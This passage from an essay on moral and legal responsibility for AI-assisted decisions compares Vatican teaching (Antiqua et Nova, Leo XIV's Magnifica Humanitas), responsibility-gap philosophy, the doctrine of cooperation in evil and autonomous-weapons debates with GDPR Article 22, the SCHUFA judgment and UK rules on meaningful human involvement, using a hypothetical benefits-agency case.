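People are responsible for the machines they build because they design them, but that would be true even if the machines were moral agents too. Only the point about conscience implies that machines cannot also be responsible. That point depends on the account of the human person in the earlier paragraphs, which draws on scripture, Aquinas and Church teaching, so it will carry less weight with readers who think that a mind is a kind of information processing. Paragraph 32 is a little more cautious, since it says that AI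 cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, while paragraph 39 does not suggest that better technology would change the answer.

Paragraph 44 says it is crucial to identify who bears responsibility for an AI system, especially one that learns, because "full moral causality belongs only to personal agents". The note acknowledges that this is difficult when nobody can follow how a neural network reached its result, or when harm appears only years later. It treats this as a problem of finding out who is responsible, and does not address the possibility that nobody might be.

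As a remedy, the paragraph proposes that human decision-makers should bear "ultimate responsibility" for decisions made with AI, and that there should be accountability at every stage. This is a demand about how to organise future decisions, and it is not enough to identify who is to blame for a past one. At the benefits agency, the human decision-maker could be the caseworker who approved the recommendation or the director who decided to use the system. Accountability at every stage would apply to both of them and to the engineers.

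Under paragraph 46, responsibility starts with the people who develop, produce, manage and oversee AI systems, but users share it. Those who use AI for a task and follow its results are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated", seemingly because delegating a power is itself a free act. That describes the director, who chose the system and the quota, better than the caseworker, whose employer gave her the tool and questioned her when she was slow. Paragraph 46 doesn't cover this kind of pressure, so a reader has to look in the Catechism for what might excuse her.

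The same paragraph says that algorithms should be trustworthy, secure, robust and transparent, which is mainly a task for their developers. It also says that regulators should ensure that all legal entities, including companies, remain accountable for their use of AI, and that users should avoid depending on it too much. Paragraph 47 adds that responsibility includes care for others and is "more than simply accounting for results achieved". An agency that recorded every error accurately could therefore still fail in its responsibility to the families.

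In its passage on war, the note repeats Francis's call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and his statement that "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." It argues that such weapons make war easier to wage, contrary to the principle that war must be a last resort. The note also warns that people who fight by remote control may have a weaker sense of the destruction they cause and of their responsibility for it. This concern applies to human overseers as much as to autonomous weapons, since someone who approves strikes on a screen is just as far from the people being killed.

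### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV succeeded Francis in May 2025 and made AI the subject of his first encyclical. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The Vatican published the new encyclical on 25 May. In a message to a UN summit on AI, released in July, the Vatican said that Leo wanted a dialogue with all men and women (Holy See Press Office, 2026). He therefore needs arguments that can persuade people who do not accept his authority.

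One of these arguments concerns what AI lacks. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* reports that Leo repeated the passage to scientists in October. He said that AI systems have no body or experiences, feel neither joy nor pain, do not mature through relationships, and "do not know from within what love ...".

This list includes responsibility itself. *Antiqua et Nova* argued mainly from freedom and conscience that a machine cannot be a moral agent. Leo's wording suggests another reason, that people come to understand responsibility by living with others and experiencing what happens to them. On this view, a chatbot that describes remorse in detail has never had anything to regret. The argument depends on AI having no experiences, which Leo states as a fact, whereas *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* leaves open whether future machines might feel pain.

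The encyclical assigns responsibility to institutions as well as to the individual's conscience. In his August *Address to Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network*, Leo XIV (2026) cited paragraph 106, which requires strong laws, supervision by independent bodies, users who understand the technology and "a political system that does not abdicate its responsibility". In the benefit case, a law could have made the agency write to the parents before it stopped their payments, and an outside inspector could have questioned the quota of 160. The caseworker might have opened the file if she had known about late wages. A minister who accepted responsibility for the agency could not simply have blamed the software.

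Leo also writes in the encyclical that calling for rigorous controls, and sometimes for slower adoption of AI, is a way of "showing responsible concern for the human family", as quoted in Aleteia's *Leo XIV warns decisions “are being entrusted to machines”* (2026). He connects this with prudence, which for Aquinas includes foresight and caution. Delay can therefore be prudent when people do not yet understand what a system will do, but this leaves open how much a government must understand before going ahead.

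Paragraph 107 concerns the values in AI systems. Engineers use "alignment" to mean making a system act on the values its makers intend. But a system can follow its makers' values and still treat people unjustly. Leo XIV told the legislators that oversight should open the ethical frameworks behind these systems to discussion and subject them to "shared standards of social justice", so that no single ideology or interest dictates the systems' values. This goes further than asking a company to publish its principles, because people outside the company must also be able to dispute them.

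In the same address he cited the encyclical on a subtle form of domination, which appears when algorithms decide who is visible, when platforms shape public debate without accountability, and when optimising systems takes priority over workers' dignity. The last example could apply to human overseers. A caseworker who has to get through 160 files a day mostly keeps the system running and has little time to supervise it.

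Leo's treatment of weapons has attracted the most attention. *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, an article in the pro-Leo newsletter Letters from Leo, reports that when he presented the encyclical, he said AI needed to be "disarmed" and called the word strong but deliberately chosen. In the text of the speech published by the Holy See Press Office (2026), he compares AI to nuclear energy, which must also serve the common good, and insists that decisions about technology must never be separated from conscience and responsibility.

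IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo's Warning About AI Weapons Reveals a Wider Divide* (2026) quotes the encyclical's statement that "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable." This is a judgment about war itself, so a war that is otherwise wrong would remain wrong even if an autonomous weapon were more accurate than any soldier and a person approved every strike.

The encyclical also argues that letting algorithms decide whom to target can obscure who is responsible. It says that those who design, authorise and use military technology must therefore remain accountable for its consequences, and that people must keep meaningful control over lethal force. This accountability would cover the engineer and the minister as well as the officer who launches the weapon. If armies enforced it, none of them could avoid responsibility by blaming the others.

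Leo is particularly concerned about speed, because pressure to decide faster than an enemy leaves less time for human judgment, even when nobody can undo the result. An agency that wrongly stops a family's benefit can at least repay the money, but an army cannot bring back someone it wrongly killed. A human approval that takes a few seconds is therefore least adequate for lethal decisions, where armies are most likely to want it. The encyclical asks states to accept strict ethical limits and public oversight, and to negotiate instead of racing to develop AI weapons.

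### Leo's addresses since August 2026

On 21 August, Leo said the legislators should guide innovation without hindering it, protect users' privacy, make the use of new technologies transparent and ensure that it strengthens democratic institutions. He said that oversight can operate at local, national and international levels. This is in keeping with subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that a higher authority should not take over what a lower one can do well.

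A week later he spoke to the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, whose members study public administration. According to Aleteia, he called it a serious problem that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines", and he regretted that states struggle to control tools that a few large companies own. He may have meant only life-and-death decisions or, given his audience, also decisions about benefits or permits. Bicer (2026), in *Pope Leo warns humanity could become ‘victim of its own inventions’*, adds that he asked the institute to find ways for public administration to help humanise digital technologies. Studies of particular agencies could confirm or correct his claim that machines are already making such decisions.

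In September Leo warned that people might get used to letting algorithms make decisions that belong only to human conscience, according to TVN24's Polish-language report *Apel papieża w sprawie AI. "Istnieje ryzyko"*. Under the Catechism, habit can reduce guilt, so if everyone in an office approves recommendations out of habit, there may be many wrong decisions and little guilt for any one of them. The managers who let the habit develop would bear more responsibility. Also in September, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, called at the United Nations for accountability in the use of lethal autonomous weapons, according to IBTimes UK.

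Leo gave his most detailed address on 30 October, to AI scientists brought to the Vatican by the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on the risks of AI. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* lists his points: the future of AI is not fixed in advance, machines are tools and not persons, people must never delegate certain decisions, AI must serve the common good, and the world needs institutions that can put existing ethical principles into practice.

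He used the second point to oppose legal personhood for AI systems, which he said would risk obscuring human responsibility and would leave people who suffer harm to "confront a faceless entity". This argument is about victims, so someone could accept it without sharing his view of what machines lack. It is weaker against a limited kind of personhood, such as the one Leibo and colleagues propose, if a court could seize an AI agent's funds and still pursue the people behind it, but it would be stronger if companies could use the machine's legal status to escape their own liability.

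His third point is ambiguous. Catholic Culture quotes him as saying that "certain decisions must never be delegated", but also that decisions affecting human life, freedom and the use of force must remain subject to "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". The first statement seems to require a person to make the decision, while the second could allow a machine to make it as long as a person monitors the machine. For lethal weapons, Leo resolved the question by repeating his call for a ban. For border control, which he also mentioned, it is less clear which he meant. Even the weaker reading would rule out a merely formal check, because an overseer who has never heard of a system's main weakness is not informed, and one who has three minutes to review a file that needs twenty can hardly be effective.

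AP's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* reports that Leo called the lack of institutions the most urgent problem. He wanted shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability, so that people could examine decisions about AI, challenge them and obtain remedies for harm. These are demands on governments and international bodies more than on individual overseers. The benefits agency would not have met them just by giving the caseworker more time. It wrote to the parents only after it had stopped their payments, so they could ask for a remedy but could not challenge the decision before it harmed them.

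## How Catholic arguments compare with the philosophy of responsibility gaps

The institutions Leo asked for could help a family find out who is responsible for a decision, but they could not guarantee that anyone is. Matthias thinks that sometimes nobody is to blame, a possibility the Vatican does not address.

Scholars have drawn only a few of the possible comparisons between the two bodies of argument. *Dealing Responsibly with Responsibility*, an essay on a website for Catholic ethicists, connects the Vatican's 2025 note with the worry that automation makes it unclear who is responsible for anything. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) discusses the popes' statements alongside a secular campaign for a treaty. Neither sorts the Vatican's claims by the four responsibility gaps or applies the doctrine of cooperation in evil to an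 office that relies on software, so such comparisons rest only on the original texts.

### Whether someone is always responsible

The Vatican and Sparrow share the premise that a machine cannot be morally responsible. Sparrow uses it to argue for a responsibility gap, in which no one is responsible, whereas the Vatican concludes that people must establish which human being is responsible. The premise alone can't settle who is right, because even if only humans can be responsible, it doesn't follow that some human is responsible in a given case.

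In paragraph 45 of the note, the Vatican comes closer to explaining why there is always someone responsible. It argues that even a system that learns without supervision pursues goals humans assigned and follows processes its designers set up. But it also concedes that people's ability to control such systems "may effectively diminish" as the systems learn more independently. Matthias could accept both statements. In his lift example, the maker chose the goal of short waiting times, but Matthias still thinks the maker had no control over the half-hour wait.

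Paragraph 44's statement that ultimate responsibility should rest with human decision-makers is therefore a demand, not a claim of fact. To meet it, managers and legislators must give a named person the information, time and power that responsibility requires. *Dealing Responsibly with Responsibility* also states a demand, that human actors "must remain identifiable" even where more automation would be efficient. An agency can fail to meet this demand, or meet it only on paper by naming the caseworker as responsible and leaving her in a moral crumple zone.

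The demand helps most with two of the four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe. Accountability at every stage would narrow the gap in public accountability. The Vatican adds in paragraph 53 that no single person can oversee the vast datasets AI systems use, so the few companies that own this data could exploit the lack of clear accountability for their own gain. Naming someone in advance also narrows the gap in active responsibility, because she then knows that preventing harm is her job.

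The gap in answerability is harder to close. The Vatican asks for transparent algorithms, but Buddeberg points out that if nobody can understand why a system reached its conclusion, a human intermediary cannot justify the result. At best, the intermediary can explain what people intended when they used the system. Buddeberg therefore considers a human in the loop useful only if that person understands both the proposed decision and the system, can weigh the moral and legal considerations in each case, and has enough time to do so.

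The culpability gap remains, because deciding that someone ought to be responsible for past harm cannot make a careful person guilty of it. Matthias thinks that people lose responsibility as they lose control over more capable machines, whereas the Vatican holds in paragraph 108 that responsibility broadens as human power grows. Both can be right. A firm that supplies software to a hundred benefit agencies has power over many more families than one caseworker does, and so has more extensive duties to them, but it may also be less able to foresee what its software will do to any one family.

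### The user who delegates and does not know

Paragraph 46 of the note makes even the careful director of the altered benefit case "ultimately responsible" for the power he delegated. The Catechism's rule on unintended effects may excuse him, however. Together with the Vatican's own view of machines, that rule seems to let a responsibility gap back into Catholic ethics:

1. Only a human being can be morally responsible.
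2. An unintended bad effect is imputable to a person only if she could have foreseen and avoided it.
3. A system that learns can cause harm that nobody could have foreseen and avoided.
4. So it can cause harm that is imputable to nobody.

The first two premises are Catholic teaching. The third is Matthias's factual claim, and the Vatican half concedes it in paragraph 45.

However, the Catholic gap is smaller than the one Matthias describes. The Catechism's example of a foreseeable effect is a death caused by a drunk driver, who cannot know whom he will hit, so it must be enough that he could foresee the kind of harm. Matthias requires foresight of the particular event. By the Catechism's standard, the careful director could foresee the family's loss.

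This still does not make the careful director guilty. The Catechism allows a person to tolerate an unwanted bad effect, such as a mother's exhaustion from caring for her sick child. A director who runs a necessary service with few errors and good safeguards seems to tolerate the remaining errors in the same way. The responsibility gap therefore remains even on the wider view of foresight, because he knew the risk in general and had good reason to accept it.

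The two texts are compatible if "ultimately responsible" means answerable. The director freely chose to delegate, so he has to explain that choice to the family, whether or not he is guilty. This reading is close to Kiener's strict moral answerability and fits the Vatican's remark that responsibility includes care for others. Catholic ethics would then allow a gap in guilt but not in answerability. The Vatican does not draw this distinction itself, so officials who turn its words into rules could take "responsible" to mean "to blame" and punish users for errors they could not have caught.

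Aquinas also separates guilt from the duty to put things right. In his discussion of restitution, he holds that someone who has another person's property must return it because he has it, even if he did nothing wrong in acquiring it. The agency still has eleven weeks of the family's money, so it must pay that back even if nobody who worked there was at fault. Whether it also owes the family for the cost of falling behind with the rent is a harder question, because the agency never held that money.

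### Cooperation in evil

Most people who contributed to the family's loss did so by helping someone else. Catholic theologians use the doctrine of cooperation in evil to judge how guilty a person is for helping someone do wrong. The doctrine is best known from medical ethics, where it applies, for example, to a nurse who must prepare a patient for an operation she believes is wrong.

Cooperation is *formal* when the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention. The theologian Germain Grisez lists three forms of it in *Living a Christian Life*, on the website Catholic Bridge. The helper may want the other person to sin, may make a choice that includes what is wrong in the other's plan, or may have a plan that requires the other to succeed in doing wrong. Formal cooperation is always wrong. A good further aim does not excuse it, according to *Bioethics in Brief*, because a good end does not justify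 an evil means.

Cooperation is *material* when the helper makes the wrong easier without sharing the wrongdoer's intention, even if she foresees that effect. Watt (2021), in *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil?*, calls cooperation in wrongdoing an everyday matter, and it would be hard to hold a job or pay taxes without some of it. Theologians therefore ask how close the help is to the wrong. A driver who knowingly takes a robber to the bank cooperates *proximately*, while a mechanic who services the car, suspecting what it is for, cooperates more *remotely*. Material cooperation is permissible only for a *proportionate reason*, which must be stronger if the wrong is serious or the help is close to it. A driver held at gunpoint may have such a reason, but one who only wants the fare does not.

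Grisez insists in *Christian Moral Principles* that a person may bear grave responsibility for what she helps bring about even if her cooperation is only material, and that fairness often rules out such help.

The doctrine applies only if a person does wrong, because software can't sin. In the altered benefit case, where everyone took proper care, there is no wrong for anyone to cooperate in. In the original case, the relevant wrong is the director's decision to have caseworkers approve files they had no time to read, with a system whose manual he had barely opened. He is the wrongdoer, not a cooperator, and his guilt depends on the rules about negligence.

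The engineers cooperated materially and fairly remotely, if they cooperated at all. They did not intend anyone to lose a benefit, they described the problem in the manual, and they did not know about the quota. They also had a reason to supply the software, because it was useful. But a warning on the caseworker's screen would have been easy to add, and it is hard to think of a proportionate reason for leaving it out. If they had learned about the quota and kept quiet, their cooperation would have been much harder to justify. It would have been formal if the agency had secretly asked for software that cut off families entitled to the money and the engineers had built it for that purpose.

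The caseworker's help was proximate, because her click stopped the payment. She helped because her supervisor questioned her when she fell behind, and she may have feared for her job. That is a serious reason, but the family stood to lose its whole income. Her guilt is reduced because she did not know about the problem with late wages. Still, she knew she was approving files she had not read, and she could have told her supervisor that three minutes was too short. Catholic theologians could reasonably disagree about whether her reason was proportionate.

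Kiener would name the same people, but would hold that they all owe the family an equally full answer. The two results are compatible because the doctrine of cooperation concerns degrees of guilt, while Kiener's account concerns who owes an answer. If the engineers had a proportionate reason to supply the software, they would be free of guilt but could still owe the family an explanation. The doctrine of cooperation better distinguishes a central part in a wrong from a marginal one, but unlike Kiener's account, it does not cover the altered case.

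The doctrine of cooperation in evil also helps people decide what to do before any harm occurs, whereas much of the debate about responsibility gaps is about who is responsible for a harm that has already happened. A caseworker with 160 files waiting could use the doctrine to decide whether to carry on, complain or refuse. Grisez values refusal partly because it bears witness to the truth, though that is a demanding standard for someone who needs the job to pay rent.

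The doctrine is hard to apply to software whose errors nobody can see in advance. Unlike a driver who knows that his passenger is a robber, the caseworker can't tell which of her 160 recommendations is mistaken. If she knows that one in a hundred is, she can expect any single approval to be probably correct, but a week of approvals will almost certainly wrong someone. She would do better to assess her part in the whole procedure than each approval separately.

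### Structures of sin

John Paul II's 1987 encyclical *Sollicitudo Rei Socialis* uses the term "structures of sin" for arrangements that keep some injustices going for years although hardly anyone involved intends them. He held that these structures always begin with personal sins, committed by individuals who set them up, strengthen them and make them hard to remove. In a 1984 document, he counted among those who commit such sins people who could have limited a social evil but did nothing out of laziness, fear or indifference. At the benefits agency, these people would include a supervisor who knew that nobody was reading the files and kept asking for 160 a day.

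Theologians have already applied the idea of social sin to AI. *Battling AI Bias*, from SJES, the Jesuits' secretariat for social justice and ecology, describes how the theologian Heyer connects it with biased systems. These systems can entrench bias through their training data, the choices people make in training and using them, and claims that their results are objective. Heyer accepts that personal sin helps create social sin, but she focuses on how sinful structures then act on people.

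John Paul II and Heyer stress different parts of the same idea, and the difference affects who is guilty. If a structure acts on people through pressure and habit, each of them is less guilty under the Catechism, and the problem of many hands arises again as a moral problem. John Paul II resisted that conclusion, writing that an institution or a structure is not the subject of moral acts and that the real responsibility lies with individuals. He is closer to Porter and colleagues, who reduce a company's moral agency to that of its members, than to List, who thinks that a group can be responsible in its own right.

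Iris Marion Young's account of structural injustice, on which Buddeberg builds, is similar to this teaching but secular. Young extends responsibility to everyone who helps to maintain an unjust process or benefits from it, which would include taxpayers who save money because the agency employs too few caseworkers. But she proposes her model as a supplement to liability for particular wrongs, whereas John Paul II traces every structure of sin to somebody's sin. Young could still call an arrangement unjust if it arose through nobody's fault, but it could not be a structure of sin in his sense.

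*Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the Vatican's AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture, examines how automation affects the people who work with it. Its contributors are North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists, and it does not have the authority of Church teaching. In his preface, Bishop Paul Tighe summarises the book's concern that AI can weaken people's freedom by manipulating them, eroding their skills and speeding up their lives. He contrasts freedom from interference with freedom to pursue what is good. Applied to oversight, this means that an employer must do more than leave the caseworker free to reject any recommendation. After years of approving files unread, she may no longer be able to recognise an unusual one. Her managers would then share responsibility for errors that she can't see.

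*AI as Person, Paradigm, and Structure*, an earlier paper by Paul Scherz, one of the book's editors, reviewed theologians' work on AI. They had considered whether AI could be a person, how it affects character, and how it is embedded in structures of sin. They proposed responses based on principles, communities and virtues, but Scherz thought none fully answered these concerns. He concluded that moral theology was still looking for something to replace the instrumentalist model, which treats technology as a tool. His criticism bears on Leo's insistence that AI systems are tools and not persons. A tool that shapes what its users notice and how fast they work can reduce their control even if it is not an agent. The Vatican partly agrees, writing in paragraph 41 that technological products reflect the worldview of their makers, owners, users and regulators.

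### Decisions to kill

Suppose an army puts a general in full charge of an autonomous weapon. He understands it thoroughly, sets its limits, and agrees in advance to stand trial for any unlawful death it causes. If this arrangement is fair to him, Sparrow's argument from *Killer Robots* no longer applies, because the relatives of the dead will know who is accountable to them.

The popes would still object to a weapon that chooses its own targets, even if a general is responsible for it. Francis's statement that no machine should ever choose to take a human life makes no exception for machines with an accountable owner. *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare Age AI*, from the US bishops' conference (USCCB), summarises the encyclical's rule as requiring that lethal force stay under "self-aware, responsible human control". The general is self-aware and responsible, but the weapon chooses the target,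 and it cannot make a moral judgment about the person it is about to kill.

Accountability would weaken only part of the papal case. According to Human Rights Watch, Francis and Leo argue that leaving lethal decisions to algorithms degrades human dignity and insulates politicians and commanders from the moral weight of what they do. The general's promise to stand trial doesn't answer the argument about dignity. It partly answers the argument about moral weight, though he may still feel less of that weight than a soldier who sees the target.

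Secular writers have made similar arguments about dignity. Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer, argued in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council that delegating the decision to kill removes the moment of deliberation that a human life deserves. Sparrow himself argued in 2016 that soldiers must be able to treat their enemies as fellow human beings even while trying to kill them, and that sending a machine to kill them may not show this respect. He acknowledged that what counts as respect depends partly on convention.

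Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that the reasons behind an action matter morally. They imagined a soldier who joins the army out of racial hatred but attacks only lawful targets. Many people would think it wrong to send him to fight, because he kills for the wrong reasons. An autonomous weapon does not hate anyone, but in their view it does not act for the right reasons either. This resembles Tomasi's argument that a weapon could obey the laws of war perfectly and still lack compassion.

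The roboticist Ronald Arkin has defended the opposite view, that machines may eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until a target is confirmed, and it will not shoot from fear or in revenge. If soldiers in a campaign would kill twelve civilians by mistake and autonomous weapons would kill five, anyone who insists on soldiers has to justify that choice to the seven people the weapons would have spared. Those seven have dignity too, and they would probably prefer the machines, even though machines lack compassion, because they would survive.

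A defender of the popes can answer that nobody may do evil for the sake of a good result, but this assumes that using the weapon is evil in itself, which Arkin's side disputes. Critics can also point to artillery and landmines, which kill people whom no soldier has considered individually. The defender may reply that those weapons are often wrong too, or that an artillery officer at least makes a decision about the target. The second reply is weaker if the general has approved the area, the type of target and the time of the attack.

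The Vatican's better reply to Arkin, in paragraph 99, is that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, which could lead to more attacks. If such weapons halved the civilian deaths in each strike but armies carried out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Whether this would happen is a factual question, and evidence that the weapons are more accurate would not settle it.

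### How much depends on theology

The Vatican bases human dignity on the belief that God created people in his image, but someone who does not share that belief can reach a similar view from Kant, who held that people must never treat one another merely as means. The Vatican itself presents human rights in paragraph 34 as common ground with others. An argument from dignity therefore does not need theology, but its secular version has fewer ways to answer the objection about the seven civilians. Catholics and Kantians may both hold that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve, but someone who judges weapons by their results has no reason to let dignity override the numbers once they are clear.

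The claim that machines lack moral judgment is true of existing weapons. In a footnote, the Vatican makes the stronger claim that even a future system that appeared truly intelligent would remain merely functional. Without that stronger claim, a reader can support a ban today but not a permanent one. People who think a mind is defined by what it does will want to see how future systems perform before they accept that no machine could judge well. The arguments about speed, irreversible mistakes and leaders who no longer feel responsible do not depend on a religious premise, and researchers can test them.

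Responses to the Vatican's writing on AI show the same division. Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, considers the many theological references in *Antiqua et Nova* fitting because the note is written mainly for people who pass on the faith. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, published an essay on a call to recognise that AI is neither human nor a god, a view the note shares. According to the essay, Silicon Valley was reportedly unimpressed. A developer who expects machines to match human intelligence has little reason to accept an argument that assumes they cannot. Religious support extends beyond the Catholic Church, however. Human Rights Watch mentions a 2023 statement in which Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups jointly called for urgent action against killer robots.

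### Decisions other than killing

Francis's argument at the G7 extended to other decisions. *Dealing Responsibly with Responsibility* quotes him as saying that the decision "must always be left to human beings", even in dramatic and urgent situations, because otherwise people would depend on the choices of machines. The essay rejects letting a machine take over the hard work of weighing and deciding, though it admits that this is tempting. It warns that a person who gives up responsibility would become a puppet.

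Danaher would let a reliable machine choose which of two patients a doctor saves, which is close to what the essay rejects. He shares Francis's fear that people may lose the ability to decide, but he sees the doctor's distress as a harm that machines could remove, whereas a Catholic could see it as part of taking both patients seriously. Neither view of the distress follows from the facts about responsibility, because a hospital could name someone to answer for the machine's choice in either case.

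Taken literally, Francis's "always" would forbid even useful automation. A system that automatically grants a benefit to every household that clearly qualifies makes decisions about people's lives, but it does not seem to harm anyone's dignity. The case for a human decision is much stronger when the agency wants to stop a payment, since the family may have an explanation that only a person would understand. Wrongly refusing a benefit can also leave a family without a home, which is worse than the money an agency loses by wrongly granting one. The popes give no general test for telling these decisions apart, so anyone who turns their principle into law has to specify which decisions need a human being and what that person must be able to do.

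## Laws that require a human in the decision

Legislators find it easier to specify which decisions require a human than what that person must do. If a law leaves the person's duties vague, an agency can comply by paying someone to approve the AI's decisions without reviewing them.

### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's overview, connects the rule with human dignity, on the grounds that nobody should become the mere object of a machine's decision.

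The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. In the benefit case, that is the agency, not the caseworker. A controller may still automate a significant decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards. If the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A controller breaches Article 22 if it automates without one of these grounds or omits the safeguards.

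In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 and a related duty to inform people, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the joint board of Europe's data protection authorities. Uber's systems had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and deactivated drivers with low ratings. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber said it had ended the first practice in 2021 and the second in 2022, and that people now review suspensions. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a note by the law firm Mills & Reeve, adds that Uber has appealed.

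In its defense, the benefits agency could claim that its decisions were not "solely" automated, and that Article 22 did not apply, because the caseworker had to approve them before any payment stopped.

### When a score is already the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a similar defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. The case began when a woman, OQ, was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

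Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The CJEU found that the score itself met all three conditions. It interpreted "decision" broadly, to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A score that plays a "determining role" in granting credit therefore counts as a decision, even though someone at the bank formally makes another decision afterwards.

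The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally would not have the information to explain it. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a controller can break it even if no one complains.

The SCHUFA judgment gives no percentage for how heavily people must rely on a score before it becomes the decision. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, the outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks behave. A court considering the benefits agency would want to know how often caseworkers reject a recommendation. If they approve nearly all of them without opening the file, the recommendation plausibly plays a determining role. But the SCHUFA case involved two separate companies, and the agency could argue that there is no similar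 gap when one body both runs the software and makes the decision. A high approval rate is also ambiguous, because caseworkers would approve nearly everything if the system were nearly always right.

Even if the recommendation counts as a decision, the agency may not have broken the law, because a statute might authorise automated benefit decisions. The CJEU held that such a statute must provide safeguards, including human intervention and a chance for people to express their view and challenge the decision. Review by someone who has three minutes and does not open the file would be a poor safeguard.

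### What the family could ask to know

People subject to an automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained this requirement in case C-203/22 in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Providing a complicated formula is not enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may help. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

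Telling the mother at the benefits agency that "the system recommended it" would fail this test. A good answer could be a single sentence, such as "The system treated a payment from your former employer as a new salary, and without that entry it would not have recommended stopping your benefit." She would have seen the mistake immediately from that explanation.

But this right applies only if the decision counts as automated under Article 22. If the agency persuades a court that the caseworker's click was a genuine human decision, the family loses its claim to this explanation. Weak oversight could then leave people worse off than openly automated decisions would. Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly addresses this problem by letting a person ask the deployer to explain the role of certain high-risk AI systems in a decision that significantly affects her, even if a human made the decision based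 on the system's output.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. Under these articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, they took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. She describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

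The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations on it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, gives five criteria. The human should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
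- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The caseworker meets the second and third, because she could reject any recommendation with a click. She probably fails the other three, because she approved the recommendation without reviewing it, nobody had told her about late wages, and she never opened the file containing the letter.

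The ICO wants people to apply these criteria every time they make a decision, so spot checks are not enough. At twenty minutes each, the caseworker could read 24 files properly in eight hours. The other 136 files in the quota would have no meaningful human involvement, and whether a family got a human decision would depend on its file's position in the pile.

Most of the employers the ICO dealt with on recruitment thought their software only supported hiring decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using it to make them. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review every score, but he looks mainly at the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. He does at least as much as the caseworker did, but the ICO still treats the red candidates' rejections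 as solely automated.

The ICO exempts simple rules, such as a shop's software rejecting a type of payment card that the owner has chosen not to accept. The agency's system looks more like it was evaluating a person, because it had to classify the mother's back pay as one kind of income or another, and it gave the case a score. The line is not sharp, though, and the agency might reply that its software makes no decisions because it only applies a rule that humans wrote.

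Failing the test does not make the agency's practice illegal, but the agency must then provide the safeguards for automated decisions. It must inform people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as medical records. The text does not clearly require the agency to provide any of these safeguards before it stops the payments. The agency might comply if it wrote to the parents afterwards and then had a competent person read the employer's letter, although the family would go without the payments in the meantime.

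These criteria are not yet settled law. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation on the guidance closed in May 2026 and that no statutory code is expected before 2027. Courts will have to take that code into account. In October the ICO asked for evidence on AI agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) quotes the ICO's director of technology regulation as saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO suggests that organisations register each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions, and mentions human approval for high-risk actions as one emerging approach. These suggestions are closer to the normative agenda of Baum and colleagues than to a rule that someone must approve every step.

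### What the AI Act asks of the provider and the deployer
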